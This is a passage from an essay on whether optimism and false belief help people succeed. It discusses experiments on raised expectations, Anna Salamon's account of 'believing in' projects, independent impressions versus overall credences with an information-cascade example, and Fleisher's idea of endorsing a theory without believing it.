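In a dialogue, Brienne argues that these techniques have a less obvious drawback. People who sometimes benefit from false beliefs have to decide, whenever something doesn't make sense, whether they want to look into it, and this slows down the habit of noticing confusion. Brienne reports acting on confusion several times a day after giving up doublethink, up from a couple of times a week. Brienne soon discovered, for example, that a boyfriend had been right for months about Brienne resenting his requests. Brienne also lost some of the techniques' benefits and was sometimes late again.

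The first reply to the dialogue, apparently from Soares, says that many rationalists lack motivation, not accuracy. He had met people who were smarter than him and reasoned better but struggled to get themselves to work. This may well be true of them, but it doesn't follow that they need false beliefs. He also admits that his own productivity might have come from luck or genetics instead of his techniques. Brienne's objection seems especially serious for a researcher. If Ines has learned to push away uncomfortable observations, she may not look closely at the one test cell that behaves differently, which may be her most useful observation of the year.

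### Choosing effort directly

Belief can improve the odds by making people work harder. If belief helps only in this way, the founder's dilemma disappears. Suppose her chance of success is 0.05 + 0.1e, where e is her effort, from 0 for none to 1 for everything she can do. The earlier formula describes a founder whose effort equals her confidence, b. If she can instead decide to work as hard as possible, her chance is 15%, the same as if she were certain of success, and she can accurately believe that it is 15%.

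Full effort raises her chance of success by 10 percentage points and success is worth 100, so the extra work is worth doing if its drawbacks to her add up to less than 10. She can see this without expecting to succeed, because the choice depends on how much difference her work makes. Someone who thought she would succeed whatever she did would have no reason to work hard, so high confidence can reduce effort as well as increase it.

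People can't always decide to work hard, as Soares says, but they can often change what makes them work. Ines can share a laboratory with people who expect to see her at nine, or arrange the job so that she spends more of the day on the parts she enjoys. Soares also suggests adopting a new goal. In his example, a woman who wants to be a rock star cuts corners and writes trite songs when she practises only to become famous, but practises constantly once she comes to love making music for its own sake. He presents this as a dark art because she adopts the new goal for ulterior reasons, but it doesn't require her to believe anything false about her chances of fame.

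Extra effort can't explain how belief would help the climber make his leap, though, because he is already trying as hard as he can. Fear makes him worse at jumping, so feeling calm would help, and looking at his landing spot might too. If he could do these things only by believing he would succeed, James would still be partly right. This is most likely to matter in short performances such as a race or an interview. It matters less in a three-year project, where a researcher who is afraid one day can repeat the experiment the next.

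Confidence can also affect other people. Tenney told the David Eccles School of Business that people expect and value optimism from entrepreneurs who are pitching to investors, whether or not it helps the business. A founder might raise more money if she were certain of success, but her investors would bear some of the financial cost of her overconfidence.

### What happens when researchers make people more optimistic

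Optimistic athletes and students often do better than pessimistic ones. Psychologists who study "positive illusions" (flattering but mistaken views of oneself and one's future) have taken this kind of association as a sign that such views are useful. But good athletes may be optimistic because they already perform well. To find out whether optimism itself helps, researchers have to change it in randomly chosen people and compare their performance with other people's.

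Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, ran a series of experiments on whether expecting to do well improves performance. In one, 102 people recruited online guessed the ages of strangers in photographs. After a practice round, the researchers told a random half that they would probably get 70% right on the real test and told the others 30%. Everyone taking the test could win money for correct answers. The researchers also described the experiment to a separate group, who predicted the scores and were rewarded for accuracy. Later experiments replaced the photographs with difficult maths problems.

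| Test | Score expected by test-takers (high / low optimism) | Actual score | Score predicted by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages, online | 65.8% / 43.9% | 42.7% / 39.4% | 60.7% / 46.5% |
| Maths, online | 68.4% / 46.5% | 45.3% / 44.0% | 67.3% / 54.9% |
| Maths, in person | 70.4% / 56.9% | 54.4% / 54.0% | 75.6% / 46.7% |
| Maths, online, second experiment | 64.1% / 48.4% | 38.4% / 45.0% | 64.7% / 50.1% |

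The feedback changed people's expectations every time, but the more optimistic group never scored significantly better. In the last experiment it scored worse, probably because the other group happened to be slightly better at maths. The difference was no longer significant once Tenney and colleagues adjusted for practice scores.

In the founder's formula, each extra point of belief adds 0.1 points to the chance of success. By comparison, raising expectations by 22 points in the first experiment raised scores by 3.3 points, or 0.15 per point of belief. In the first maths experiment, the figure was 0.06. Both results are compatible with a small benefit like the founder's and with no benefit. But a rough calculation from the spread of scores suggests that neither is compatible with much more than 0.4 points per point of belief. That is well below the full point that an S-shaped curve with several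 self-confirming beliefs would need, at least over the range of expectations the researchers tested.

Even the people predicting the scores expected belief to add less than one point for each point of optimism. When the researchers told a new group exactly how optimistic each set of age-guessers had been, the group predicted that a 22-point difference in expectations would produce a 14-point gap in scores. That is about 0.64 points for each point of optimism, at least four times the measured effect.

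The maths and age-guessing tests gave people little opportunity to benefit from persistence. So Tenney and colleagues also asked 310 people to search for Waldo, a cartoon character hidden in crowded pictures, and let them give up on a picture whenever they liked. The researchers told some people they were good at finding Waldo and others they were bad at it. The optimistic group searched for 15.0 minutes on average, about 20% longer than the pessimistic group's 12.4. The optimistic group found 5.6 of the 12 Waldos and the pessimistic group found 5.3, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The people predicting the results had expected 8.1 and 6.1.

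So optimism made people try for longer, but the extra time seems to have done them little good, though by the same kind of rough calculation, the data are compatible with the optimists finding anywhere from slightly fewer Waldos to about 16% more. Tenney and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar result. Bouffard-Bouchard (1990) changed what 64 students thought of their ability at a verbal task by altering the feedback they received. Students with more faith in their ability completed more problems but didn't get more of them right.

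Optimism may still help in other settings. These tasks took minutes and depended heavily on skill, and none of the participants had to decide whether to continue for another year. Tenney and colleagues accept that optimism could matter more when effort alone determines success, or when it gets people to try something they would otherwise avoid. In research, 20% more persistence could be valuable because one more month sometimes produces the result, but it could also mean spending 20% longer on an idea that was never going to work.

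Expecting success may increase motivation in some people and reduce it in others. Tenney and colleagues cite a study in which North Americans were more motivated by early success and Japanese participants by early failure. Some people also deliberately predict that they will do badly to make themselves prepare properly, a strategy psychologists call defensive pessimism. Telling such a person that she is sure to succeed might make her less likely to do so.

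### What people advise others to believe

Many people seem to agree with James. In *Prescribed Optimism*, Armor, Massey and Sackett (2008) asked participants how people in situations such as starting a business or having heart surgery should think about their prospects. On average, participants recommended optimism over accuracy, and replications had the same result.

How much optimism people recommend depends on what the belief is for. Tenney and colleagues gave 80 people stories, told them the main character's true chance of success, which was between 65% and 75%, and asked what she should think it was. If she needed motivation to work hard, participants wanted her to overestimate her chance by about 8 percentage points. If she had important decisions to make, they recommended an estimate that wasn't significantly different from the truth.

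It also depends on what "optimistic" means. In *Do People Prescribe Optimism, Overoptimism, or Neither?*, Miller and colleagues (2021) gave 331 students similar stories but asked the question in two ways. Students on average recommended some optimism when asked whether it would be best to be optimistic or pessimistic, but leaned towards underestimating the likelihood of success when asked whether the character should overestimate or underestimate it. In two further studies, students recommended feeling optimistic and thinking optimistically, but still not overestimating the odds. These students seem to want roughly what Ines has, a hopeful attitude and a sober estimate of the odds, but their advice can't show that she will do better with it.

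A person could try to be accurate when making a decision and overconfident when carrying it out. Some evidence suggests that people already tend to do this, since they express more optimism when acting on a decision than when making it. This would suit the climber, who no longer needs to judge his odds accurately once he jumps, but it suits research less well because carrying out the plan produces the evidence for the next decision. Ines can stop thinking about her odds between review points, but if she is overconfident while testing cells, she may blame a dead cell on a faulty wire and leave it out of the count.

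## What is "believing in" a project, if it is not a prediction?

If Ines shouldn't raise her forecast to help herself work, she needs another way to get whatever confidence gives people. Two writers in the rationalist community have suggested what that might be. Nate Soares thinks it is a feeling she can have at any odds. Anna Salamon thinks it is more like an investment, in which a person puts time or money into a project and fits her smaller choices to it.

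### A feeling that fits any odds

Soares describes a sober swimmer who has a 17% chance of winning, which is better than average in a race of ten. Common wisdom still favours her rival, who is certain he will win, because he will supposedly push himself harder, while she will despair as soon as she falls behind.

Soares thinks the swimmer can have her rival's excitement and focus without sharing his forecast. He imagines two rationalists who assume that she has to choose between accuracy and speed. The beginner says that accuracy is for people who care more about truth than about swimming. The more experienced one says that rationality is about winning, so she should give up her accurate belief if it slows her down.

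He mostly leaves his hope alone. When he gets excited about something, he doesn't crush the feeling by reminding himself that it will probably fail. He already knows that, and he doesn't think it bears on whether he may feel hopeful. He suspects that many rationalists lose the feeling of certainty by accident. They learn that they can never be certain of anything, which improves their forecasts, but they also come to find the feeling itself repulsive.

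Soares also associates the feeling with childhood arguments with his brother, when he was badly calibrated, so he still distrusts it in similar situations. This seems sensible, because someone who feels certain in an argument may stop listening. A swimmer doesn't run that risk, since there is nothing to listen to until the race is over. Ines is like the swimmer while she assembles cells, but not while she interprets the results.

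Soares says the way to separate feelings from forecasts differs greatly between people, and his evidence is his own experience. The experiments by Tenney and colleagues suggest that the rival gains less from his certainty than people commonly assume, since raising people's expectations barely improved their scores. But the experiments didn't compare excited people with calm people who had the same sober expectations, so they don't show whether the swimmer would go faster if she took Soares's advice.

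Someone can be excited about a project without knowing what to do next. Ines could be thrilled about her battery and have no idea which electrolyte to order. Salamon's account addresses this more fully.

### Bets and pledges

Salamon's *Believing In* (February 2024) compares beliefs to bets, and believing in something to backing it on Kickstarter, where people pledge money to projects that go ahead only if they raise enough. Unlike a spectator's bet on a horse race, a pledge helps decide whether the project happens.

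One of Salamon's examples is a guest who believes in turning a party into a dance party. Suppose this will happen if at least five people get up to dance, and each of the ten other guests has an independent 40% chance of getting up. If she stays in her seat, the chance of success is 37%. If she gets up, she needs only four others, and the chance is 62%. She can improve her odds by getting up and still forecast them accurately, unlike the founder, who could improve her odds only by overestimating them.

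The comparison with Kickstarter is imperfect because backers keep their money if a project misses its funding target. Ines will have spent her three years whether or not the battery works, so she has more reason to estimate its chance of working before she commits them.

In Salamon's translation, "I believe in X" means that X will give good returns if people invest in it, or that the speaker is already investing in it. The details depend on context.

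| What someone says | Roughly what it means, according to Salamon |
|---|---|
| "I believe in this bakery" | I am investing in it, and I predict that further investment from me and others will pay off. |
| "I believe in being honest" | I am investing in acting honestly, or I predict that you would benefit from doing so. |
| "I believe in you" | I predict that good things will come of what you do. I will help when it's easy, and I'll bet some of my reputation that others will be glad if they help too. |
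| "I believe in atoms" | I act and reason on the premise that atoms are real. |

Salamon is least sure about atoms, and it seems more natural to say that the speaker just thinks atoms exist. "I believe in you" is also less settled than the table suggests. One commenter replied that they use it to mean that a bet on the person's success would be a good one.

The bakery translation is about further investment, which can pay off even if the bakery will probably fail. A busy bakery will probably do well but may have no use for another £10,000. Suppose a struggling bakery has a 20% chance of surviving, survival is worth £100,000, and a £10,000 oven would raise the chance to 40%. The oven adds £20,000 of expected value, so an investor could reasonably believe in the struggling bakery more than in the busy one.

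"Good returns" can include benefits to other people. Salamon counts these when others notice them and repay the investor, perhaps only with gratitude. In one of her examples, the other guests' appreciation makes up for the awkwardness of being the first to dance. In the other, Martin Luther King invested in civil rights and now receives huge appreciation for it. But King was murdered in 1968, and much of that appreciation came too late to repay him. A simpler explanation is that he wanted equality. Salamon's definition allows this too, since it includes whatever is directly good for the investor's own goals.

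### How it differs from forecasting

Wanting snow tomorrow is no reason to expect it, but wanting a project to succeed is a reason to invest in it. Salamon therefore says that people should prefer to believe in good things, other things being equal. Another difference is that people give a forecast a probability but say they believe in honesty "very strongly".

Salamon imagines Bob, who has invested deeply in a new bakery and will probably carry on through considerable hardship, but won't be too surprised if it fails. She thinks that if we could know only one thing about Bob, we would often rather know how committed he is than what odds he gives the bakery of succeeding. This depends on who is asking. A baker wondering whether Bob will still turn up in March needs to know how committed he is, while a bank lending him money also needs the odds.

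People also have more reason to make their commitments public than their forecasts. Villagers can plan better if they know what their neighbors have committed to, and a guest who wants to dance needs to know who else would join in. Forecasts can be useful to others too, but announcing that it will snow doesn't make snow more likely.

Salamon adds that it helps to believe in something simple enough to keep in mind and care about. She cites the tidying consultant Marie Kondo, who claims that people find tidying easier when they have a single vision of the house that they love. Salamon also thinks that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, ran much better once separate organisations took over its conferences and its training in reasoning. This is her impression of one organisation, and its staff may simply have had more time for research once they stopped organising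 conferences.

Believing in a project still resembles forecasting in that people act on both and can check both for consistency. Suppose Bob's plans depend on 200 customers a day. If each takes three minutes to serve, he needs ten hours to serve them all, so one till and an eight-hour day won't be enough. He can notice this without knowing whether 200 people will come. To know whether he can afford the lease, however, he needs a forecast of how many will.

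People can also stop believing in something because of evidence. Salamon's example is Marxism, which many people gave up partly because of Stalin's atrocities. She suspects that a kind of market helps groups decide what to believe in. In her toy model, people publicly commit resources to projects, and a project goes ahead once it has enough support. Backers gain reputation if others come to like the project, which gives their next pledge more weight, and lose reputation if it fails.

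This would be hard on Ines, who has a 90% chance of losing reputation even if her decision to try was a good one. Someone who backed a foolish project and got lucky would gain reputation. To reward good judgement, observers would have to know what odds each person gave at the start and check them against the results of many projects. So even a market in commitments would work better if people published their forecasts too.

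### The three-hour email

Salamon uses the example of writing a difficult email to show how someone can believe in one completion time and predict another. She aims to finish the email in about three hours, which helps her make many small decisions, such as how long to look for a word and whether a clumsy paragraph is good enough. Without a target, she might work for several minutes on an arbitrary sentence and then hurry through more important ones.

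The email would take her three hours if the printer worked, nobody phoned with anything urgent, and she didn't discover any major new confusion while writing. She expects it to take longer, because many things could slow her down and almost nothing could speed her up. For contrast, she mentions an email that takes three hours if all goes smoothly but ten hours on average.

Both figures can be right. Suppose five things could go wrong, each with an independent 35% chance, and each would add four hours. They add seven hours on average, so her forecast should be ten. There is only about a 12% chance that nothing goes wrong, but that is still more likely than any other particular course of events. For example, the chance that the printer breaks and everything else goes well is about 6%.

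If she used the ten-hour forecast as her target and spent all ten hours writing, the printer could still break and people could still phone, so she would expect to finish after seventeen hours. She should therefore use three hours when deciding whether to rewrite a sentence, and ten when deciding whether she has time for anything else that day or telling someone when to expect the email.

Salamon thinks that people often give unrealistic completion times because they lack separate concepts for a target and a prediction. This may well explain some of the optimism, but it doesn't explain Kahneman's textbook team well. If the team's hopeful estimates had only been targets, we would expect its members to have also had less optimistic forecasts, and to have used them when deciding whether to continue.

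### Investing for a while

Salamon knows what a finished email looks like, but people often have to begin before they can picture the result accurately, as with a new friendship or a blog post whose ideas they haven't worked out. Since she doesn't yet have the post's exact words, she can only decide to work towards a rough picture of it and change the picture as she learns.

*Believing In* treats believing in X as something close to predicting that investing for a while, as though building X, will have good results. It denies that believing in X means predicting that X itself "will work and be good". Salamon adds that believing in X is also a choice, since someone could predict that investing would have good results and still not invest.

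Suppose Ines starts with a ceramic design and gives that exact design a 2% chance of reaching her target. The other 8 percentage points of her 10% chance come from designs she hasn't thought of yet, which she expects to find by building the ceramic one and seeing how it breaks. She can believe in the ceramic design, in Salamon's sense, while being 98% sure it won't work. Spending six months on it may still be the best use of her time.

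A prediction of "good results" is very easy to defend, because even after six wasted months Ines could almost always say that she had learned something. She can avoid this by deciding beforehand what would count as a good result, such as finding out why the cells crack. She might give that a 60% chance. If she does this every six months, she will have six forecasts to check by the end of the project, instead of one.

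### Twenty hours of games

Salamon learned to keep her forecasts separate from her targets partly by playing difficult games for about 20 hours, trying to keep playing to win while knowing she would probably lose. By the end, she could try fully whether or not she expected to succeed.

She thinks this was hard at first because missing a target hurt her ego. She flinched from the possibility of failure, as though failing would show she had been wrong. She thinks missing a target would have hurt less if she had understood that she was predicting only that aiming at it would be useful. She says two acquaintances, Adam Scholl and Ben Weinstein-Raun, have learned something similar, though each thinks about it differently.

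This is one person's testimony, with some support from two people she knows, and she doesn't describe any measurements. Her forecasts about games would be easy to check. If she played forty games and gave herself a 20% chance of winning each, she should win about eight. Winning only one would suggest that she had been too hopeful, and winning twenty that she had been too gloomy. It would be harder to check whether she tried as hard as she would have in a game she expected to win.

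The skill may not carry over to research either. A player can lose a game, feel bad for a minute and start another, but Ines may have only one important failure to practise on, and it will come after three years.

Salamon is particularly curious about how well this works in teams, though she sees no obstacle in principle. In a comment, she adds that people working together may need a shared set of assumptions that differ from what each of them believes. One practical difficulty is that colleagues can't see each other's private forecasts. When Salamon works alone, she knows that her target for the email is three hours and her forecast is ten. If she tells a colleague only "three hours", he may schedule a meeting for the fourth hour. Team members would have to give both numbers and remember which is which.

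### Is it only a forecast and a pledge?

LessWrong's readers review old posts every year to find those that have lasted. They reviewed the posts from 2024 in late 2025 and early 2026. According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, they nominated 671 of the year's 4,826 posts, and 363 people voted. In *Deeper Reviews for the Top 15 of the 2024 Review*, the organisers also asked for more detailed reviews, "especially critical ones", of the leading posts.

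Ben Pace wrote that Salamon's post had possibly influenced him more than any other from 2024. Before reading it, he had thought that people who talked about what they believed in were just failing to have proper beliefs. Another reviewer saw something correct in the post but was less impressed. This reviewer wanted to reduce "I believe in X" to an ordinary belief that investing in X has good results, plus a public declaration of support. Both ideas are familiar, and on this view Salamon mainly combined them.

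The declaration can make a project worth attempting. A LessWrong commenter imagines friends who are thinking of starting a band. They all think it has a 70% chance of success if everyone stays and almost none if anyone leaves, and that it is worth the effort if the chance is at least 50%. If there are four of them, each with an independent 90% chance of staying, the chance that they all stay is 66%, and the band's chance of success is only 46%. If promising each other to stay raises each person's chance of staying to 97%, the band's chance rises to 62%. The commenter suggests that people claim to be certain of success partly to win this kind of trust. But a plain promise to stay could win it without any false claim about the band.

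The reduction still leaves out the picture of the project that a person plans from. An investor might predict that Bob's bakery will pay off, announce her support and give him £10,000. She would then have done both things on the reviewer's list. Bob has also worked out how the bakery will run with 200 customers a day, and he uses this picture, which the investor may not have, to decide how many tills to buy and when to start the ovens. Salamon mentions this part in her comment, where she describes believing in something as investing effort based on assumptions that usually differ from one's ordinary beliefs.

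Believing in a project doesn't always require supporting it publicly either. A writer can believe in her novel and tell nobody. She is then coordinating only with herself, so that what she writes in March fits what she wrote in January. Without a prediction or a declaration, her belief is roughly a plan, along with the assumptions she makes in following it. Philosophers such as Bratman had already described something similar.

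The reviewer also describes the three-hour target as "semi-self-aware self-deception". This would be fair if Salamon expected to finish in three hours, but she says she expects to take longer. She can truthfully believe that the email will take three hours if nothing goes wrong, and pace her writing by that. The criticism would also be fair if she told the recipient to expect the email in three hours. Many people probably do tell the recipient this and believe it, so the criticism may fit them better than her.

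Another reviewer finds the idea helpful but distinguishes the two attitudes less carefully. This reviewer says a friend pulls off large projects because he has "delusion on his side", and then says the friend has a lot of believing in, which is different from delusion. The reviewer also says the work is more achievable than the friend's colleagues think, so the friend's higher estimate may be more accurate than theirs. We would have to ask the friend for odds to find out whether he is deluded.

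The same reviewer gives a better example. A friend says he is going to take up exercise. The reviewer doubts it, and a simple calculation suggests there is no point in inviting him for a run, but the reviewer thinks it is good to invite him anyway, as a way of believing in him. That calculation assumes the invitation has no effect on whether he takes up exercise. If it raises the chance from 20% to 25%, and his taking up exercise is worth 100, the invitation is worth 5, which is probably more than the trouble of asking. The reviewer can invite him and still think he will probably give up.

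When the post first came out, this reviewer thought it was dangerous because the idea might spread more easily than its usefulness deserved, and people might then stop describing what they saw in their own words. Salamon replied that she had made the idea easy to spread by using a common English phrase that clashes with "belief", a central concept on LessWrong. Fewer people would have noticed if she had called it "targets" or "aims". She thinks the choice was fair if her account roughly predicts what people ordinarily mean by "believing in". It does for believing in bakeries and dance parties, but less well for believing in atoms. "Target" would also have been a clearer word for the three-hour email, since nobody would mistake a target for a forecast.

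In her own review, Salamon also defends the idea by arguing that people have to find projects worth considering before they can compare them, and that there are far too many possibilities to evaluate each one. Thirty yes-or-no decisions about a plot allow about a billion novels. She thinks people search better when they care about what happens and let themselves have visions than when they try to be detached judges. This is plausible, and calculating expected value doesn't tell Ines which batteries to imagine. But once she has imagined one, her affection for it is a poor guide to its chances of success.

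Salamon also suggests that believing in things has its own mathematics. In a later comment, she says that ordinary probabilities are exactly right for things that beliefs don't affect, such as the weather or organic chemistry, but that people need something different when they coordinate a complex action. She admits she doesn't have all the mathematics. Ordinary probability and expected value were enough for the examples of the party, the band and the email, so it isn't yet clear what the new mathematics would add.

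The reviewer who proposed the reduction also applies it to people who say they believe in family or in democracy, which we usually take as a statement of basic values that evidence can't refute. If they are partly predicting that investing in democracy has good results, then evidence about how democracies turn out should affect how strongly they believe in it. Some people would accept this. Others would support democracy even if it governed slightly worse than the alternatives, because they think people have a right to choose who governs them. When they say "I believe in democracy", they express something that no forecast of its results would change.

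## What does an inside view add when it is reported beside an overall credence?

Salamon keeps a target for her email beside a forecast of when she will finish it. Some people in the same community also give two forecasts: an independent impression, often called an "inside view", and an all-things-considered credence. Ines would say 15% on her own reasoning and 10% all things considered.

### A name for the missing belief

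In April 2008, Rolf Nelson complained in a comment on Overcoming Bias that there was no agreed term for a person's opinion before they had factored in everyone else's. Finney (2008) responded the same day in *Naming beliefs*. He thought these opinions were arguably more helpful to know than adjusted ones, even for majoritarians, who think people should adopt the majority's view. This makes sense, because the majority's view is not much of a guide if the people who hold it are just following each other.

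According to the EA Forum wiki's entry *Independent impression*, Yudkowsky proposed the phrase and Salamon seconded it. In 2009, Salamon and Steve Rayhawk recommended separating impressions, based only on evidence a person has verified herself, from beliefs, which also draw on other people's impressions. The economist Robin Hanson liked the proposal but saw a difficulty in deciding whether a fact that someone has just looked up in an encyclopedia, or vaguely remembers looking up years ago, is part of their impressions or only of their beliefs.

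The distinction received little further discussion until 2017, when Katja Grace used it in several posts and Gregory Lewis independently drew an equivalent one. Michael Aird's *Independent impressions* (2021) then set out the idea as three norms. Aird tries to keep track of his independent impressions separately from his all-things-considered beliefs, to feel comfortable reporting an impression that experts don't share, and to make clear which of the two he is reporting.

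Aird lets an impression draw on other people's reasons, which is more practical than the 2009 version, under which Ines could use almost no measurements except her own. But impressions formed Aird's way aren't fully independent. If Ines and four colleagues all rely on the same faulty measurement, all five impressions will include the same mistake.

### How a private opinion gets lost

Aird's main reason for the norms is to avoid information cascades, in which people follow earlier judgements and so stop adding information of their own. Suppose a panel of five must judge whether a battery design is sound, starting from even odds. Each member has run a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. They vote in turn, and each hears the earlier votes but not the others' test results. Anyone whose credence is then exactly 50% votes with her own test.

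The first two members get favourable results and vote in favour. Given both results, the chance that the design is sound is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%. The third member's test is unfavourable, which cancels one of the favourable tests and leaves her at 70%, so she votes in favour too. She would have done the same after a favourable test, so the fourth member learns nothing from her vote and is in the same position as the third was.

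| Panel member | Private test | Independent impression | Credence if members share only votes | Credence if members share impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Favourable | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | Favourable | 70% | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | Unfavourable | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | Unfavourable | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| 5 | Unfavourable | 30% | 70% | 30% |

All five vote in favour, although three of their tests were unfavourable. An outsider who counted the votes as five separate tests would be about 99% sure that the design was sound, but the tests together justify only 30%. If the members had also shared their impressions, the last two would have voted against.

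Adding more voters doesn't solve the problem. With an unsound design, the first two tests are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. Otherwise they cancel out and the next two voters start afresh. So a long line of voters will eventually settle on the wrong answer about 16% of the time (9/58). If 25 people announced their test results and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 2% of the time.

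A credence reveals more than a vote does. If the third member had said "70%", her listeners could have worked out that her test was unfavourable, since a favourable one would have taken her to 93%, but only if they knew exactly how she had weighed the earlier votes. Gertler (2018), in *EA Concepts*, gives an example of what happens when people don't work out the opinion behind a reported credence. Aaron and Max are equally good forecasters, and each means to give both opinions equal weight. Aaron tells Max there is a 60% chance of rain. Max had thought 80%, so he averages the two and says 70%. Aaron then averages Max's 70% with his own 60% and gets 65%, which counts his own opinion twice because Max's 70% already included it. If Max had said "80% before you spoke, 70% now", they would both have reached 70%.

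Reporting the inside view mostly benefits other people. If Ines tells her colleagues only "10%", she is giving them a figure that partly reflects their own 5%. If she also reports her inside view of 15%, they can see what her reasoning adds. One commenter on Gertler's post observed that people widely agree with this principle but rarely follow it. Reporting the inside view probably matters most late in a discussion, when someone with an unfavourable impression is about to agree with everybody else.

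People can form their impressions separately and still all be wrong. The members of Kahneman's textbook team wrote down their estimates separately. This stopped them from copying one another, but it didn't make any of them consider how long other teams had taken.

### Which judgement should guide a career?

Aird bases his decisions on his all-things-considered beliefs. His independent impression is that people who work on risks to humanity's future should give more priority to the risk of a permanent dystopia. Few others who have thought hard about these risks seem to agree, so he moves partway towards the prevailing view and uses the adjusted belief to choose his research and plan his career. *Models vs beliefs*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar distinction. It argues that people make more intellectual progress if they share what their own models predict, though they might well bet on someone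 else's belief if their lives depended on it.

A commenter gave Aird three arguments for following independent impressions instead. First, if everyone did so, people would spread across projects roughly as their opinions do, whereas people who shared one overall view might crowd into the project it favoured. Second, people know their own reasoning in more detail, and someone who defers may discover years later that she misunderstood the view she was acting on. Third, people may work harder on a project if they can see for themselves why it should succeed.

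Aird accepted the points about detail and motivation but disputed the one about spreading out, partly because people are good at different things. Suppose Alice thinks X is the most important problem and Bob thinks Y is. If Alice is much better suited to Y, and they trust each other's judgement, the best arrangement may be for Alice to work on Y and Bob on X. Aird also thinks it would be wasteful for everyone to form a well-informed impression of every question that bears on their career. He thinks people can avoid crowding by keeping track of their uncertainty and dividing their efforts deliberately, like an investor with a portfolio.

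A small calculation partly supports him. In *Rational Endorsement*, the philosopher Will Fleisher imagines two rival theories, A with an 80% chance of being true and B with a 20% chance. Suppose there are ten researchers, and each one who works on the true theory has an independent 50% chance of proving it.

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that someone proves the true theory |
|---|---|---|
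| 10 | 0 | 79.9% |
| 8 | 2 | 94.7% |
| 6 | 4 | 97.5% |

If eight researchers' impressions favour A and two researchers' favour B, following those impressions gives a much better chance of success than putting everyone on A. Dividing the work deliberately, using only the shared 80% credence in A, does slightly better still. The tenth person to join A adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success, while the first to join B adds 10. A researcher who is 80% sure of A can therefore have an excellent reason to work on B without persuading herself that B is likelier.

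She does need to know what the other nine are doing. A reply to Aird made this point and suggested that a job offer may be a clue, since whoever is paying for the work may know better where people are scarce. When nobody has that knowledge, following independent impressions is a reasonable substitute.

### Defending a theory without believing it

Philosophers of science have discussed the same problem for decades. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, begins with phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Almost every chemist in Europe accepted the theory in the 1770s, but by 1804 they had abandoned it. Kitcher imagines that all the chemists had followed the evidence in the same way. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, they all switch to Antoine Lavoisier's rival theory shortly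 after noon on 23 April 1787. But if nobody works on a theory until the evidence favors it, it is hard to see who will find that evidence.

Kitcher therefore thinks a community does better if some of its members work on the less likely theory. Fleisher says that Kitcher, and later Michael Strevens, explained how ambition could bring this about. Scientists give credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, so a scientist who wants fame may prefer an unlikely theory that few others are working on. Fleisher thinks someone who cares only about the truth should be able to make the same choice rationally.

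His example is Ellie, an entomologist who studies the Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think that the moth's bright wings warn predators that it is toxic. Ellie thinks so too, on balance, but hardly anyone is working on a newer theory, that the moths use the colours to signal to one another. She takes up this theory, defends it in print and sometimes asserts that it is true. Away from work, she admits that she doesn't believe it.

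Fleisher calls Ellie's attitude "endorsement". Within her field, she is ready to assert the theory, feels obliged to defend it, reasons from it, plans her research around it and sticks with it through serious counterevidence. She must not know that the theory is false, and her aim in endorsing it must be to help inquiry go well. It would be irrational for her to believe a theory she considers more likely false than true, but she can rationally endorse it.

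Fleisher says that a researcher may choose a theory partly because it excites her, since people are more motivated to work on things they like. But he doesn't count every benefit as the right kind of reason. A good sandwich shop near the laboratory might keep her well fed and thinking clearly, but the standards of her field don't allow her to endorse a theory for that reason. And though her excitement can help decide which theory she should work on, it has no bearing on whether the theory is true.

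Fleisher's decision theory also makes researchers stubborn, because a researcher values endorsing a theory significantly more once she has endorsed it, and so stays with it even if its probability drops a long way. This seems better than Morton and Paul's proposal that commitment should raise the amount of evidence she needs to change her mind, because her credence can still follow the evidence. But the extra value needs a justification. After three years, Ellie knows a lot about moth behaviour, so she can contribute more to work on the signalling theory than a newcomer could. Any extra value beyond that would reward her just for having started, and might keep her on the theory when she could do more good elsewhere.

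Simulations by the philosopher Kevin Zollman suggest that scientists would need someone like Ellie even if they shared all their evidence. His simulated scientists choose repeatedly between two methods, learn from their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and always use whichever method looks better so far. When everybody sees every result, early bad luck can make them all drop the better method, and then nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. Groups whose members saw only two neighbours' results found the better method more often. Fully connected groups also did better when their members were very stubborn about their initial opinions, but stubbornness combined with poor communication kept groups from agreeing at all.

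The simulated scientists share results, not opinions, so reporting independent impressions wouldn't stop them from settling on the wrong method. To prevent that, someone has to keep trying the method that looks worse. The mistake may matter little, though, because in the main simulations one method worked 50% of the time and the other 49.9%.

Zollman's historical example is weaker evidence than the simulations. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 people, but his method was unsuitable for detecting the relevant kind. On the usual account, his study persuaded researchers to give up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and Robin Warren and Barry Marshall didn't show that they do until the 1980s. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, examined the English-language literature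 from the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had already abandoned the idea. So the case doesn't show that scientists shared a misleading result too widely. It may still show that they would have benefited from having someone like Ellie, because hardly anyone worked on the correct theory for decades.

Ellie doesn't have to hold out forever. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many factors that help teams solve problems, including individual inertia, do so by keeping a variety of solutions under consideration while the team is still deciding.

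In *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher argues that Ellie can sincerely assert a theory she doesn't believe, because her assertions don't deceive anyone. This is plausible among colleagues who know that researchers often speak as advocates. *Endorsement and assertion* (Fleisher 2019) distinguishes asserting a theory to advocate it from asserting something to add to a field's common stock of information. A student or a journalist may not be able to tell which Ellie is doing, and even a colleague could get it wrong. If the first two members of the battery panel had voted in favour only as advocates, the others would have followed them just as they followed the two favourable tests. Ellie can prevent this mistake by saying what odds she gives the theory.

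### What two numbers leave out

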